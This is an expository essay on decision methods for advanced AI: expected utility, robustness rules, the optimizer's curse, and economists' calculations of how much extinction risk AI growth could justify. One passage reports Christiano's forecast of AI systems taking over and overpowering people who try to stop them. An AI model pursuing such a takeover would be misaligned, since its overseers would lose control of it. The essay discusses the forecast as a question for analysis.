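# Expected value and robustness methods for decisions about advanced AI

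## Choosing when the model may be wrong: the problem and the basic rules

Decision theory studies how to choose between options whose results are uncertain. Most of its methods start from a model, which consists of a list of possible states of the world, the result of each option in each state, and often a probability for each state. People who do not trust their model can use two families of methods. Bayesian methods keep a single set of probabilities, however rough, and select the option with the highest average result. Robustness methods look for an option that still does acceptably if the model is wrong. They include Robust Decision Making, which tests strategies across many futures; info-gap theory, which ranks options by how wrong an estimate can be before the option fails; and several older worst-case rules.

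In advanced AI, two different kinds of decision-maker face the choice between these families of methods. One is an AI agent, a program that acts by itself in pursuit of a goal, such as driving a car or completing a long software job. The other is a strategist, meaning an official, funder or laboratory head who must choose a policy for AI development or for alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The agent makes many choices and sees how most of them turn out, while the strategist makes few and may never repeat one.

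### Why each decider may lack a trustworthy model

Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, describe a robot that perceives obstacles through a noisy sensor. If the robot treats every reading as correct, it may eventually make a disastrous decision. The usual solution is Bayesian updating, in which the robot assigns a probability to each possible position of the obstacle and revises it with every new reading. But this depends on how accurately the robot knows the sensor's error rate, which may also be an estimate. They point out that the best policy for a given set of probabilities is usually very sensitive to small changes in them, so a slight error in the estimate can noticeably worsen the agent's performance.

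Ordinary training does not make an agent wary of this. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) starts from an earlier finding that agents with memory that learn across many tasks come to behave as if they were maximising expected reward under a prior, meaning the probabilities a decider assigns before seeing further evidence. Such agents treat an unfamiliar situation as though they knew the odds. The paper illustrates this with two boxes of coloured marbles. In the left box, the reward for every marble is known, and the average is zero. In the right box, the reward for the blue marbles is unknown. An expected-reward agent can fill the gap by assuming that each blue marble is equally likely to give −1, 0 or +1. The right box then also averages zero, so the agent is indifferent between the boxes, even though it knows one average and has only assumed the other.

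The strategist's problem, by contrast, is that hardly any data of the right kind exist. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for cases where they do not, usually because the situation is too close to unique to belong to any such group. The arrival of AI systems that outperform people at almost everything would be a case of uncertainty, because there are no earlier arrivals from which to gather statistics.

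Knight wrote that the distinction between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty has no bearing on conduct in a single isolated case, because the person puts the judgment into the form of a probability and acts on it like any other. The only decisions he could imagine an intelligent person treating as wholly isolated were those with a whole fortune or a life at stake, and a decision about losing control of AI arguably qualifies. His view therefore gives some support to the Bayesian side, although many writers now call unmeasurable uncertainty "Knightian" and people often cite him as if he had concluded that it needs its own rule of choice.

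### Risk, ambiguity, misspecification and deep uncertainty

From here on, risk means uncertainty with known probabilities. Suppose an AI agent has read 100,000 invoices of one standard form and misread 200 of them. Its operator can expect about two errors in the next thousand and plan for them.

Ambiguity, which many sources call Knightian uncertainty, is uncertainty to which no one can reliably assign a single probability. Badings and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose mass is somewhere between 950 and 1,050 kilograms. The mass affects how the car accelerates, but without more information there is no reason to think 1,000 kilograms is more likely than 960. Weighing the car would reduce this ambiguity. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that, more generally, ambiguity shrinks towards risk as an agent learns.

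Misspecification is the case in which none of the models a decider considers is the true one. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) distinguishes it from ambiguity, where the decider trusts that enough evidence would lead to one of the models she is considering. Under misspecification, she withholds that trust. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes a medical example. The company Epic built a system to predict sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which happens only after somebody suspects the disease. More records of the same kind would probably have made the developers more confident in a bad model.

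Computer scientists use the term *realizability* for the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses an agent considers, which rules out misspecification. Formal decision theory, following the statistician Abraham Wald, often makes a similar assumption. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) says this assumption is often questionable, and compares the correct model to the phoenix in an old Italian verse, which everyone says exists though nobody knows where.

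When several people make a decision together, they may also disagree about the model. Deep uncertainty means that the parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, the right model or its probabilities. The dispute over whether people will keep control of AI is a good example.

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent the technique of training AI on human ratings. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots" on Earth. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as saying that a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a person trying to stop the US military. In an interview with Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10%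 than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers press ahead without precautions that slow them down. He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path.

Narayanan and Kapoor instead expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, because people and organisations change slowly. They note that electric power took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station to show up in productivity statistics. Narayanan later qualified this view in a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, saying that the framework holds "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that makes AI better. The day after Christiano's first lecture, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the core of the view in *The missing quadrant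 in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that human and organisational change will determine how fast society can transform.

A strategist cannot simply average the two views, because Christiano offers a probability, while Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they had not tried to quantify theirs. They disagree mostly about whether very capable systems would overcome the obstacles that slowed earlier technologies. The answer affects both how likely a disaster is and what a given policy would do. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic interventions would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

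### Expected utility and Ellsberg's urn

The Bayesian rule needs two inputs. One is a utility $u(a,s)$, a number for how good the result of option $a$ is if the world is in state $s$. The other is the probability $p(s)$ of that state. The expected utility (or expected value) of the option is the sum of its possible utilities, each multiplied by its probability:

$$EU(a)=\sum_{s} p(s)\,u(a,s)$$

The decider takes the option with the highest total. The probabilities in the formula need not come from statistics. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if a person's preferences obey certain axioms, the person chooses as if maximising expected utility under one set of probabilities, which can be inferred from those preferences. For anyone who accepts the axioms, ambiguity is then no obstacle, because everyone has a prior, even people who say they have none.

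Daniel Ellsberg found choices that do not fit expected utility theory. In the best-known version, an urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. People first choose between winning a prize if a ball drawn from the urn is red and winning the same prize if it is black. Many choose red. They then choose between winning if the ball is red or yellow and winning if it is black or yellow. Many of the same people choose black or yellow.

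The first choice implies $p(\text{red})>p(\text{black})$. The second implies $p(\text{black})+p(\text{yellow})>p(\text{red})+p(\text{yellow})$, which simplifies to $p(\text{black})>p(\text{red})$. No set of probabilities satisfies both. The two choices also violate one of Savage's axioms, the sure-thing principle, under which a payment common to two bets (here, whatever yellow pays) should not affect the choice between them.

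In both cases, people prefer the bet whose chance of winning they know, which is one third for red and two thirds for black or yellow. This preference for known probabilities is called ambiguity aversion. It differs from risk aversion, a preference for a surer, smaller gain over a gamble with a higher average payoff when the probabilities are given. Risk aversion cannot explain these choices, because every bet has the same two payoffs, the prize or nothing.

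Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described the behaviour as deliberate and orderly. He wrote that people who choose this way act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimates, though they do not expect the worst. Savage himself chose this way when Ellsberg tested him. Scholars still disagree about whether such choices are errors. Formenti considers them defensible, at least when the stakes are high enough, but anyone who accepts Savage's axioms has to count them as mistakes.

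### Rules without probabilities, and an example

Other rules don't use probabilities. An invented example shows how they work. A strategist must choose between three policies, and each policy has a utility from 0 to 100 in each of three possible worlds.

Fast development does very well if alignment is easy. If alignment is hard, it does badly even when there are visible warnings, because developers at full speed have little time to act on them, and it ends in disaster when there are none. Staged development includes stopping rules, which cause some delay but make up for it in the world with warnings. In the world without warnings, almost nothing triggers the rules. A long pause gives up much of the benefit of AI in every world, and its score barely changes between them.

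Regret is how much worse a policy does in a given world than the best policy for that world:

$$R(a,s)=\max_{b}\,u(b,s)-u(a,s)$$

In the table, regrets stand in brackets after the scores.

| Policy | Alignment easy | Alignment hard, visible warnings | Alignment hard, no warnings | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast development | 100 (0) | 20 (50) | 0 (40) | 0 | 50 |
| Staged development with stopping rules | 80 (20) | 70 (0) | 10 (30) | 10 | 30 |
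| Long pause | 40 (60) | 45 (25) | 40 (0) | 40 | 60 |

A strategist who maximises expected utility must first assign probabilities to the three worlds, and here the best policy depends on those probabilities. With 80%, 10% and 10%, in the order of the table, fast development scores highest at 82, against 72 for staged development and 40.5 for the pause. With equal probabilities, staged development scores highest at about 53. With 20%, 20% and 60%, the pause scores highest at 41, against 36 for staged development and 24 for fast development. Three experts who agreed on every score in the table could therefore recommend three different policies because they disagreed about the probabilities.

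Maximin, the rule that Wald brought into statistics, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is best. The policies' worst scores are 0, 10 and 40, so the strategist pauses. Because only the worst scores count, the strategist would still pause if fast development scored 1,000 in the easy world. This illustrates the standard complaint against the rule, that following it can mean giving up any amount of benefit in one world for a small gain in another, however improbable the second world is.

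Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. That option is staged development, with a largest regret of 30, compared with 50 for fast development and 60 for the pause. The pause drops from first place to last because this rule counts missed benefits as losses, and a pause misses many benefits if alignment was easy.

Under minimax regret, the ranking of two policies can, oddly, depend on whether a third is available. Suppose someone adds a crash programme of defences that scores 0 in the first two worlds and 100 in the world without warnings. The best available score in that world is now 100, so the largest regret of staged development rises to 90 while that of the pause stays at 60. Under this rule the strategist should now pause, although the scores for staging and pausing have not changed and the new programme, with a largest regret of 100, would not be chosen.

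Satisficing means seeking a result that meets a set requirement rather than the best result, and most of the effort goes into setting that requirement. If the requirement is a score of at least 40 in every world, only the pause meets it. If it is at least 10 in every world, staged development also meets it, and the strategist needs another reason to choose between them.

All of these calculations assume that the three worlds are the only possible ones, but the model may be misspecified and leave some out. For example, a rival country's laboratories might keep building during the pause and reach dangerous systems first. The table has no column for that world, and the pause might score far below 40 in it. A strategist who chose the pause by maximin would be guaranteed a score of at least 40 only in the three listed worlds.

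## The case for maximising expected value

If a possible world is missing from the table, an expected-value maximiser would add a column for it, estimate each policy's score there and give the world a probability. Bayesians treat ignorance in general this way, by assigning probabilities to whatever they do not know. They need not believe that these probabilities are accurate. They argue that the strategist has to choose some policy anyway, that the choice should depend on how likely each world is as well as how good or bad it is, and that writing the probabilities down lets other people see and dispute the grounds for the choice. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Charles Jones have both put numbers on decisions about AI in this spirit.

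Philosophers defend maximising expected utility in two main ways, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. One defence is that the rule works well in the long run. This argument applies well to an AI agent that makes thousands of similar small choices, because its average result will tend towards the expected value, provided its probabilities are right and no single error is ruinous. It gives a strategist who sets AI policy once little reason to follow the rule. The other defence rests on representation theorems, which apply to single choices as well.

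### What the axioms demand and what the theorems prove

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern studied choices between lotteries, meaning gambles with known probabilities. They set out conditions, or axioms, that a rational person's preferences should meet. In the usual modern version there are four:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries, if only to call them equally good.
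- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a 30% chance of A and a 70% chance of C is better than a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of C. The same holds for any other split and any C.

The usual defence of transitivity is the "money pump", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out. Someone with circular preferences who owns A will swap it for B, swap B for C, and then pay to get A back, ending up where she started but poorer. Completeness is harder to defend. Many philosophers think rationality constrains only the judgments a person holds, and does not oblige her to have a view on every pair of options. Most decision theorists therefore require only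 that she could fill the gaps without breaking the other axioms.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy the axioms exactly when some utility function $u$ represents them, so that she weakly prefers lottery $L$ to lottery $M$ if and only if

$$\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)\;\ge\;\sum_i q_i\,u(x_i)$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities that $L$ and $M$ give to outcome $x_i$. The function is unique apart from its zero point and its unit, as with temperature scales.

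This gives the scores in the policy table a precise meaning. Staged development scores 80 if alignment is easy, which means the strategist is indifferent between that result for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of the best result in the table (100) and a 20% chance of disaster (0). If she would accept the gamble only with a 99% chance of the best result, she should have written 99. The scores therefore already include her caution about disaster. The common complaint that expected value ignores risk applies to averages of money or lives rather than to averages of utility.

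Maximising expected value also requires more than a ranking of the outcomes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a walker facing a 60% chance of rain decides whether to carry an umbrella. With utilities of 0 for getting wet, 5 for carrying the umbrella and 10 for walking dry without it, taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. With utilities of 2, 4 and 8, which rank the outcomes in the same order, leaving it at home has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4.

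Savage's theorem does not require known probabilities. His options, which he called acts, assign an outcome to every state of the world. A person must rank all conceivable acts completely and transitively, and must obey the sure-thing principle, the axiom that Ellsberg's subjects broke. Her ranking of prizes must not depend on which state occurs, and her choice of which of two events to bet on must not depend on the size of the prize. The remaining conditions are more technical, and one requires that she can divide the states ever more finely. Together these conditions ensure that her choices reflect a single set of probabilities. To find the probability she gives to the world without warnings, one could let her choose between winning a prize in that world and winning the same prize if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 is red. The number of red balls that makes her indifferent is her probability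 in per cent.

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, who are among the critics of Savage's theorem, report in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (2009) that many people think no other mathematical result in the social sciences compares with it. But the theorem doesn't determine which probabilities to hold. Two strategists who put the chance of an AI disaster at 1% and 90% can both satisfy every axiom. Bayesians also appeal to Wald's complete class theorem and to the sure losses that inconsistent bettors face, though these matter mostly for what they imply about rival rules.

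### Three priors and a test

Suppose three experts accept the scores in the policy table: an optimist, a pessimist and one who gives the three worlds equal probability. As before, the best policy (in bold) depends on the prior. The last row averages the three experts' results.

| Probabilities (easy; hard with warnings; hard without) | Fast development | Staged development | Long pause |
|---|---|---|---|
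| 80%, 15%, 5% | **83** | 75 | 40.75 |
| One third each | 40 | **53.3** | 41.7 |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | 24 | 36 | **41** |
| Average of the three experts | 49 | **54.8** | 41.1 |

The average is what a Bayesian would use if she found the three experts equally credible. She treats each expert's view as a model $M_k$, gives it a probability, revises that probability when data $D$ arrive, and averages across the models:

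$$P(M_k\mid D)\propto P(D\mid M_k)\,P(M_k),\qquad EU(a\mid D)=\sum_k P(M_k\mid D)\,EU(a\mid M_k, D)$$

She never has to rely on just one model, and a model that predicts badly loses weight. But the procedure only moves weight among the models on her list, so it does not guarantee a good answer if all of them are false.

The same arithmetic gives the value of research. Suppose a laboratory can spend a year testing its systems for signs of misalignment. If alignment is hard and there are visible warnings, the tests find such signs 80% of the time. In each of the other two worlds, they find them 10% of the time. The rate is low in the world without warnings because tests miss the failures that occur there.

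The optimist would choose staged development if the tests found trouble and fast development if they did not. The tests raise her expected score from 83 to 87.45, a gain of 4.45 points. The pessimist would pause after a clean result and switch to staged development after a bad one, for a gain of 3 points. The tests are worth nothing to the expert with equal probabilities. A bad result would move her probabilities to 10%, 80% and 10%, and a clean one to 45%, 10% and 45%, but staged development has the highest expected score in both cases. Learning for certain which world she was in would be worth 16.7 points to her, which is the most that any research on the question could be worth.

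To a Bayesian, the table shows what the choice depends on. The experts can argue about the probability of failure without warning instead of about "caution" in general, and they may not need to agree on an exact number. With these scores, fast development can rank first only if the probability that alignment is easy is at least 39%, and the pause can rank first only if the probability of the world without warnings is at least 45%. If the experts agreed only that both probabilities were below these thresholds, they would have to choose staged development.

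A critic would object that the answer in the same table depends on an arbitrary input. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes this objection to forecasts of human extinction from AI, while granting that by the time there is concrete evidence of such a risk it may be too late. If the forecasts are that unreliable, any result calculated from them is unreliable too, however careful the arithmetic. The Bayesian can correctly reply that the other rules also disagree about these three policies, but this does not make any of the three priors more credible.

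### Consistent beliefs may still be unreasonable

In *Rationality of Belief*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2004) generalise the critic's complaint by arguing that consistency is not sufficient for reasonable belief. They imagine a graduate student who is certain that he is among the best economists in the world. When he fails his exams, he updates correctly and concludes that his professors cannot recognise his talent. He is deluded, even though he may satisfy all of Savage's axioms throughout.

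The standard remedy for part of this problem is never to assign a probability of 0 or 1 to something that evidence could bear on. Suppose the student is only 99% sure that he is brilliant, and that brilliant students fail 1% of the time and others 30%. One failure lowers his confidence to 77%, and a second lowers it to about 10%. The remedy works for him because he keeps taking exams, but a strategist who is 99% sure that AI is safe may get no comparable series of tests before the decision that matters.

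Gilboa and his co-authors also argue that consistency is not necessary. Suppose a person has tossed her own coin 1,000 times and seen 500 heads, and a stranger hands her another coin. A Bayesian will probably assign 50% to heads for both, although only the first figure rests on evidence. She can add a description of her evidence to the states of the world, but then she needs a prior over the larger set of states, and the more the states include, the less evidence is left to base that prior on. If a state describes everything relevant, including all the evidence she will ever gather, her prior has to date from before she had any evidence. Gilboa and his co-authors do not object to probabilities over a limited set of states, especially when similar problems have come up before.

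Their later paper gives the practical example of a government considering war against a country that may be building nuclear weapons. Its experts disagree about the probability that the weapons will be ready within a year. If a probability of 90% would justify war and 20% would not, Gilboa and colleagues think it irrational to pick 90% and act as though it were established. They suggest either keeping to a default, in this case peace, or planning for the worst case. AI policy poses a closely similar problem, except that the two sides disagree about which policy should count as the default.

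Bayesians can reply that these alternatives have faults too, and the critics agree. A default favours the status quo whether or not the status quo deserves it, and maximin breaks the sure-thing principle, which the critics themselves call eminently rational. They conclude that some decisions may have no perfectly rational answer, and that people must trade consistency against having reasons for their beliefs. This seems fair, but it shows only that a government may decline to name a probability, not that it will then choose better than one that named a rough probability and checked how much the answer depended on it.

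How much the axioms bind someone may depend on how she reacts to breaking them. In *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm*, Gilboa (2014) calls a decision irrational for a person if an analysis she could have made at the time would embarrass her. Savage faced something like this test when the economist Maurice Allais showed him that his answers to a set of gambles were inconsistent, and he changed them. A strategist who understands the sure-thing principle, breaks it and feels no embarrassment is not irrational by Gilboa's definition. Most Bayesians would find that far too lenient, and Gilboa concedes that a person could avoid embarrassment by failing to see the point of the axiom.

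### Small worlds

Savage did not think his own theory applied everywhere. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, recalls that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use the theory outside a "small world", where people can work through the implications of everything they might later learn. On Binmore's reading, Savage thought a sensible prior came at the end of a long process. A person imagines each possible course of future evidence, asks what she would believe after it, and adjusts these beliefs until they are consistent. Only then does she have a single prior, from which Bayes's rule can recover all the beliefs she has already worked out.

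In a large world nobody can finish that work. The person may meet an event she never considered, and she then has to revise her list of states as well as her probabilities. Binmore compares Bayesians who ignore this to people who use Euclid's geometry on the whole surface of the Earth, where the angles of a large triangle add up to more than 180 degrees. By his standard, an AI agent playing chess is in a small world, since he counts games as small almost by definition. An agent on the open internet is in a large world, as is someone planning for systems that nobody has built yet.

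The usual Bayesian answer is to reserve some probability for "something not on the list". The listed worlds then no longer add up to certainty, but the strategist still has to score each policy in a world she cannot describe, and those scores will be more speculative than even the score for a silent alignment failure. A better answer is that every practical method works with a list, including robustness methods, which test options against futures that somebody thought of. Binmore's own conclusions are milder than his comparison suggests. He thinks Bayesian decision theory is arguably as good a modelling tool as any on offer, or better, and does not object to statisticians using priors that have worked well on similar problems. But he rejects the claim that it is the only rational way to decide, and doubts that adjusting a few axioms will produce a theory for large worlds.

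Some of the evidence he collects supports the Bayesian side. In experiments that gave subjects little reason to suspect the experimenter of rigging the draw, Binmore and others found little of the ambiguity aversion that Ellsberg described. People may therefore prefer known odds partly because they distrust whoever filled the urn, which would be sensible for a Bayesian. He warns against calling this a triumph for expected utility, which seems to predict choices reasonably well only among subjects who pass some other test of rationality.

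### The optimizer's curse

Even with a reasonable prior over worlds, the scores are estimates, and the highest of several estimates tends to be too high. Suppose two policies are each truly worth 50, and an analyst's estimate of each is equally likely to be 40 or 60, independently of the other. Each estimate is unbiased, but the higher of the two is 60 in three cases out of four and 40 in the fourth, so it averages 55. The policy that looks best is therefore worth 5 points less than its estimate, on average.

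James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. In their simplest case, which the forum page *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are each truly worth zero, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is also 0.85. It shrinks as the true values move apart, but more slowly than they first thought. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their original simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 rather than 0.22, even though the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time.

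The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that the curse makes people expect too much of the option they choose, but does not in itself make the choice a bad one. That holds when all the estimates are about equally noisy, but when some are much noisier than others, the choice suffers too. The pseudonymous blogger titotal found this in *The best cause will disappoint you* by simulating a charity evaluator. The true effects of 30 programmes varied with a standard deviation of 100 lives. The estimation error had a standard deviation of 50 lives for half the programmes and 200 for the other half, the speculative ones. An evaluator who simply backed the highest estimate chose a speculative programme 93% of the time, usually wrongly. Ignoring the speculative programmes saved nearly twice as many lives. An AI policy whose benefits nobody has measured has the same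 unfair advantage over one with a modest record.

The Bayesian remedy is to pull each estimate towards a prior, and to pull harder on the noisier ones. With normal distributions, the adjusted value is

$$\hat v=\alpha V+(1-\alpha)\mu,\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{1+\sigma_e^2/\sigma_t^2}$$

where $V$ is the estimate, $\mu$ is the prior mean, $\sigma_e$ is the spread of the errors and $\sigma_t$ is the spread of the true values. In titotal's example $\mu$ is zero and $\alpha$ is 0.8 for the well-studied programmes and 0.2 for the speculative ones. An estimate of 250 lives becomes 200 in the first group and 50 in the second. With this correction the evaluator chose well-studied programmes 90% of the time and did better than under any of the simpler rules.

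Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, had made a similar argument about charity in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He asked readers to compare a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Almost anyone would trust the older one's rating more. A website that ranks beers adjusted for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66. With that formula, the new restaurant would get 3.97 and the old one 4.70. The site gave no reason for choosing ten, and Karnofsky recalled that its rankings changed dramatically when it changed the number.

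He was arguing against the general practice of ranking options by explicit expected-value estimates alone, however rough the inputs. One of his several examples was the claim that charities working against human extinction must be the best ones because any imaginable chance of success, multiplied by so much value, beats everything else. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone offers an estimate of $X$ so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of $X$. The adjusted value is

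$$\frac{X}{X^2+1}$$

An estimate of 1 shrinks to 0.5, an estimate of 10 to about 0.1, and an estimate of 100 to about 0.01. Beyond a certain point, larger estimates should count for less.

This result depends heavily on the normal distribution, which gives very large true values almost no probability before anyone looks at the evidence. The philosopher Toby Ord objected in the comments that neither a normal nor a log-normal prior is right for such extreme cases. The experts disagree partly about whether AI could have effects far outside ordinary experience, so a strategist cannot settle the matter by assuming a normal prior. The correction is also hard to apply. As titotal points out, nobody observes the true spread of effects or errors, and errors shared between options weaken the curse, so an analyst who assumes the errors are independent will correct too much.

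Ord also argued that Karnofsky agreed with maximising expected value and objected only to calculating it badly. Amodei thought this missed the point. He accepted expected value as a goal but held that explicit calculations usually mislead, and compared them to explaining the Second World War by simulating every elementary particle. He thought rules of thumb such as "stable societies are good" would often come closer to the true expected value than an attempt to compute it.

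Karnofsky himself preferred intuition and several independent lines of argument to a formal correction. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* goes further, arguing that a less robust estimate deserves less weight even after a Bayesian adjustment. A strict Bayesian cannot accept this, because a proper adjustment already accounts for the lack of robustness, and discounting the estimate again counts the same doubt twice. The further discount makes sense only for someone who suspects that the adjustment was wrong.

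## Expected-value calculations about AI risk and timing

Some writers have made explicit calculations about AI anyway, with inputs as rough as those Karnofsky distrusted. The highest extinction risk they find worth taking ranges from about 2% to 97%, depending on how they value wealth and years of life. These limits do not depend on how likely a disaster actually is.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

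Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone for each year that people use it. Society chooses the number of years, $T$. If it survives, everyone keeps the higher level of consumption for good, and if it does not, utility is zero. Expected utility is then proportional to

$$e^{-\delta T}\,u(c_0e^{gT})$$

where $\delta$ is the yearly risk, $g$ is the growth rate and $c_0$ is consumption today. Another year of use makes everyone richer by $g$ and adds a chance $\delta$ of losing everything. It is worth continuing until

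$$\frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c}=\frac{g}{\delta}$$

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States it is about 6, because the figures officials use imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, and average consumption is about $40,000 a year. The right side is 10, so people should use the AI until they are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

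How rich that is depends on the curvature of the utility function, or how fast extra money loses its value. Economists measure this with $\gamma$, which is higher for more risk-averse people. At $\gamma=1$, utility is logarithmic and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount. The value of a year of life then rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold before society stops, which takes 40 years and brings a 33% chance of extinction. At $\gamma=2$, consumption has to grow by only 57%, so society stops after four and a half years, with a 4% risk. At $\gamma=3$, the risk is about 2%.

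The answer falls so far because utility has a ceiling whenever $\gamma$ is above 1. With Jones's numbers and $\gamma=2$, utility is $7-1/c$, where today's consumption counts as 1. Utility is therefore 6 today and would be 7 with infinite wealth, so the possible gain of 1 doesn't justify a large risk of losing 6. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so enough growth can outweigh almost any risk.

The yearly risk matters just as much. If it is 2% instead of 1%, the right side of the condition drops to 5, which is below 6, and society should never start using the AI. Jones describes both figures as completely made up. A Bayesian with logarithmic utility who thought them equally likely would use the AI for about seven and a half years, at a total risk of about 11%. This policy is wrong at either rate, but it is a smaller mistake than stopping at once if the rate is 1%, or continuing for 40 years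 if it is 2%.

A second model in the same paper replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at the moment of adoption. Jones calculates the highest risk at which adopting the AI is still better than an ordinary future with 2% growth. He also lets the AI halve the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, and considers an extreme case in which it immediately delivers infinite consumption.

| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
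|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma=1.01$ (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| $\gamma=2$ | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| $\gamma=3$ | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

For a risk-averse society, halving the death rate is worth far more than infinite wealth, because longer life adds years at close to maximum welfare, while wealth only moves each year closer to that maximum. Jones discounts future welfare at 1% a year after allowing for births, and mortality adds another 1%, so an endless series of equally good years is worth $1/0.02=50$ years. Halving mortality raises this to $1/0.015$, or about 67. A 25% chance of losing those 67 years leaves an average of 50, so longer life justifies a risk of up to 25% even without any gain in wealth.

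Caring more about the future can raise or lower the limit on acceptable risk. When Jones lowers the discount rate so that later generations count for more, the limit in the infinite-consumption case with $\gamma=2$ falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't change mortality. If AI halves mortality, the limit rises from 30% to 91%, because later generations would live longer too.

### What to spend on reducing the risk

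The first paper leaves out the possibility of paying to make AI safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes it for granted that developers will build the AI and looks for the best safety budget. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide on safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth

$$0.01\times\$10{,}000{,}000=\$100{,}000$$

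per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). The sum buys protection for all of a person's remaining years, so a society could spread it over the decade or two before the danger arrives, at 5–10% of GDP a year. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

This assumes that the money removes the whole risk. In his baseline, a 1% risk of extinction arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it, and a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best budget is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best budget falls to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, and to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%. These figures give no weight to future generations. Counting one more generation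 of the same size raises the baseline budget to 29.5%.

There is also a point below which the best budget is zero. Spending is worth starting only if, roughly,

$$\xi\,T\,W>1$$

where $\xi$ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, $T$ is the number of years available, and $W$ is the expected loss of life from the removable risk (its probability multiplied by the value of the lives), in years of GDP. In the baseline this is $0.5\times10\times0.6=3$. If the risk were 0.1% rather than 1%, it would be 0.3, and society should spend nothing. Two officials who agree about everything except whether the risk is 1% or 0.1% would therefore disagree about whether to have a programme at all.

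Jones deals with this uncertainty by solving the model 10 million times with randomly drawn inputs, including a risk between 0 and 2%. The best budget averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When he lets the risk go as high as 10%, the average rises to 20.7%. That wider range fits expert opinion better. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded.

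The 8.1% figure is the average of the best budgets from 10 million runs, each calculated as if the government knew the true inputs. A government that does not know them has to set one budget for all the cases. Under expected-value theory, it should choose the budget with the best average result, which may be higher or lower than 8.1%. The simulation is therefore better evidence that large budgets are often justified than that 8.1% is the right one.

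### When to launch superintelligence

If longer lives can justify a 25% risk, much longer lives can justify more. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. He counts only the interests of people now alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. On average, these people have about 40 years left. If superintelligence cured ageing, and everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country (about 0.07% a year), they could expect about 1,400. An immediate launch with a probability $x$ of killing everyone then gives a longer life expectancy than never launching if

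$$(1-x)\times1400>40,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x<1-\frac{40}{1400}\approx97\%$$

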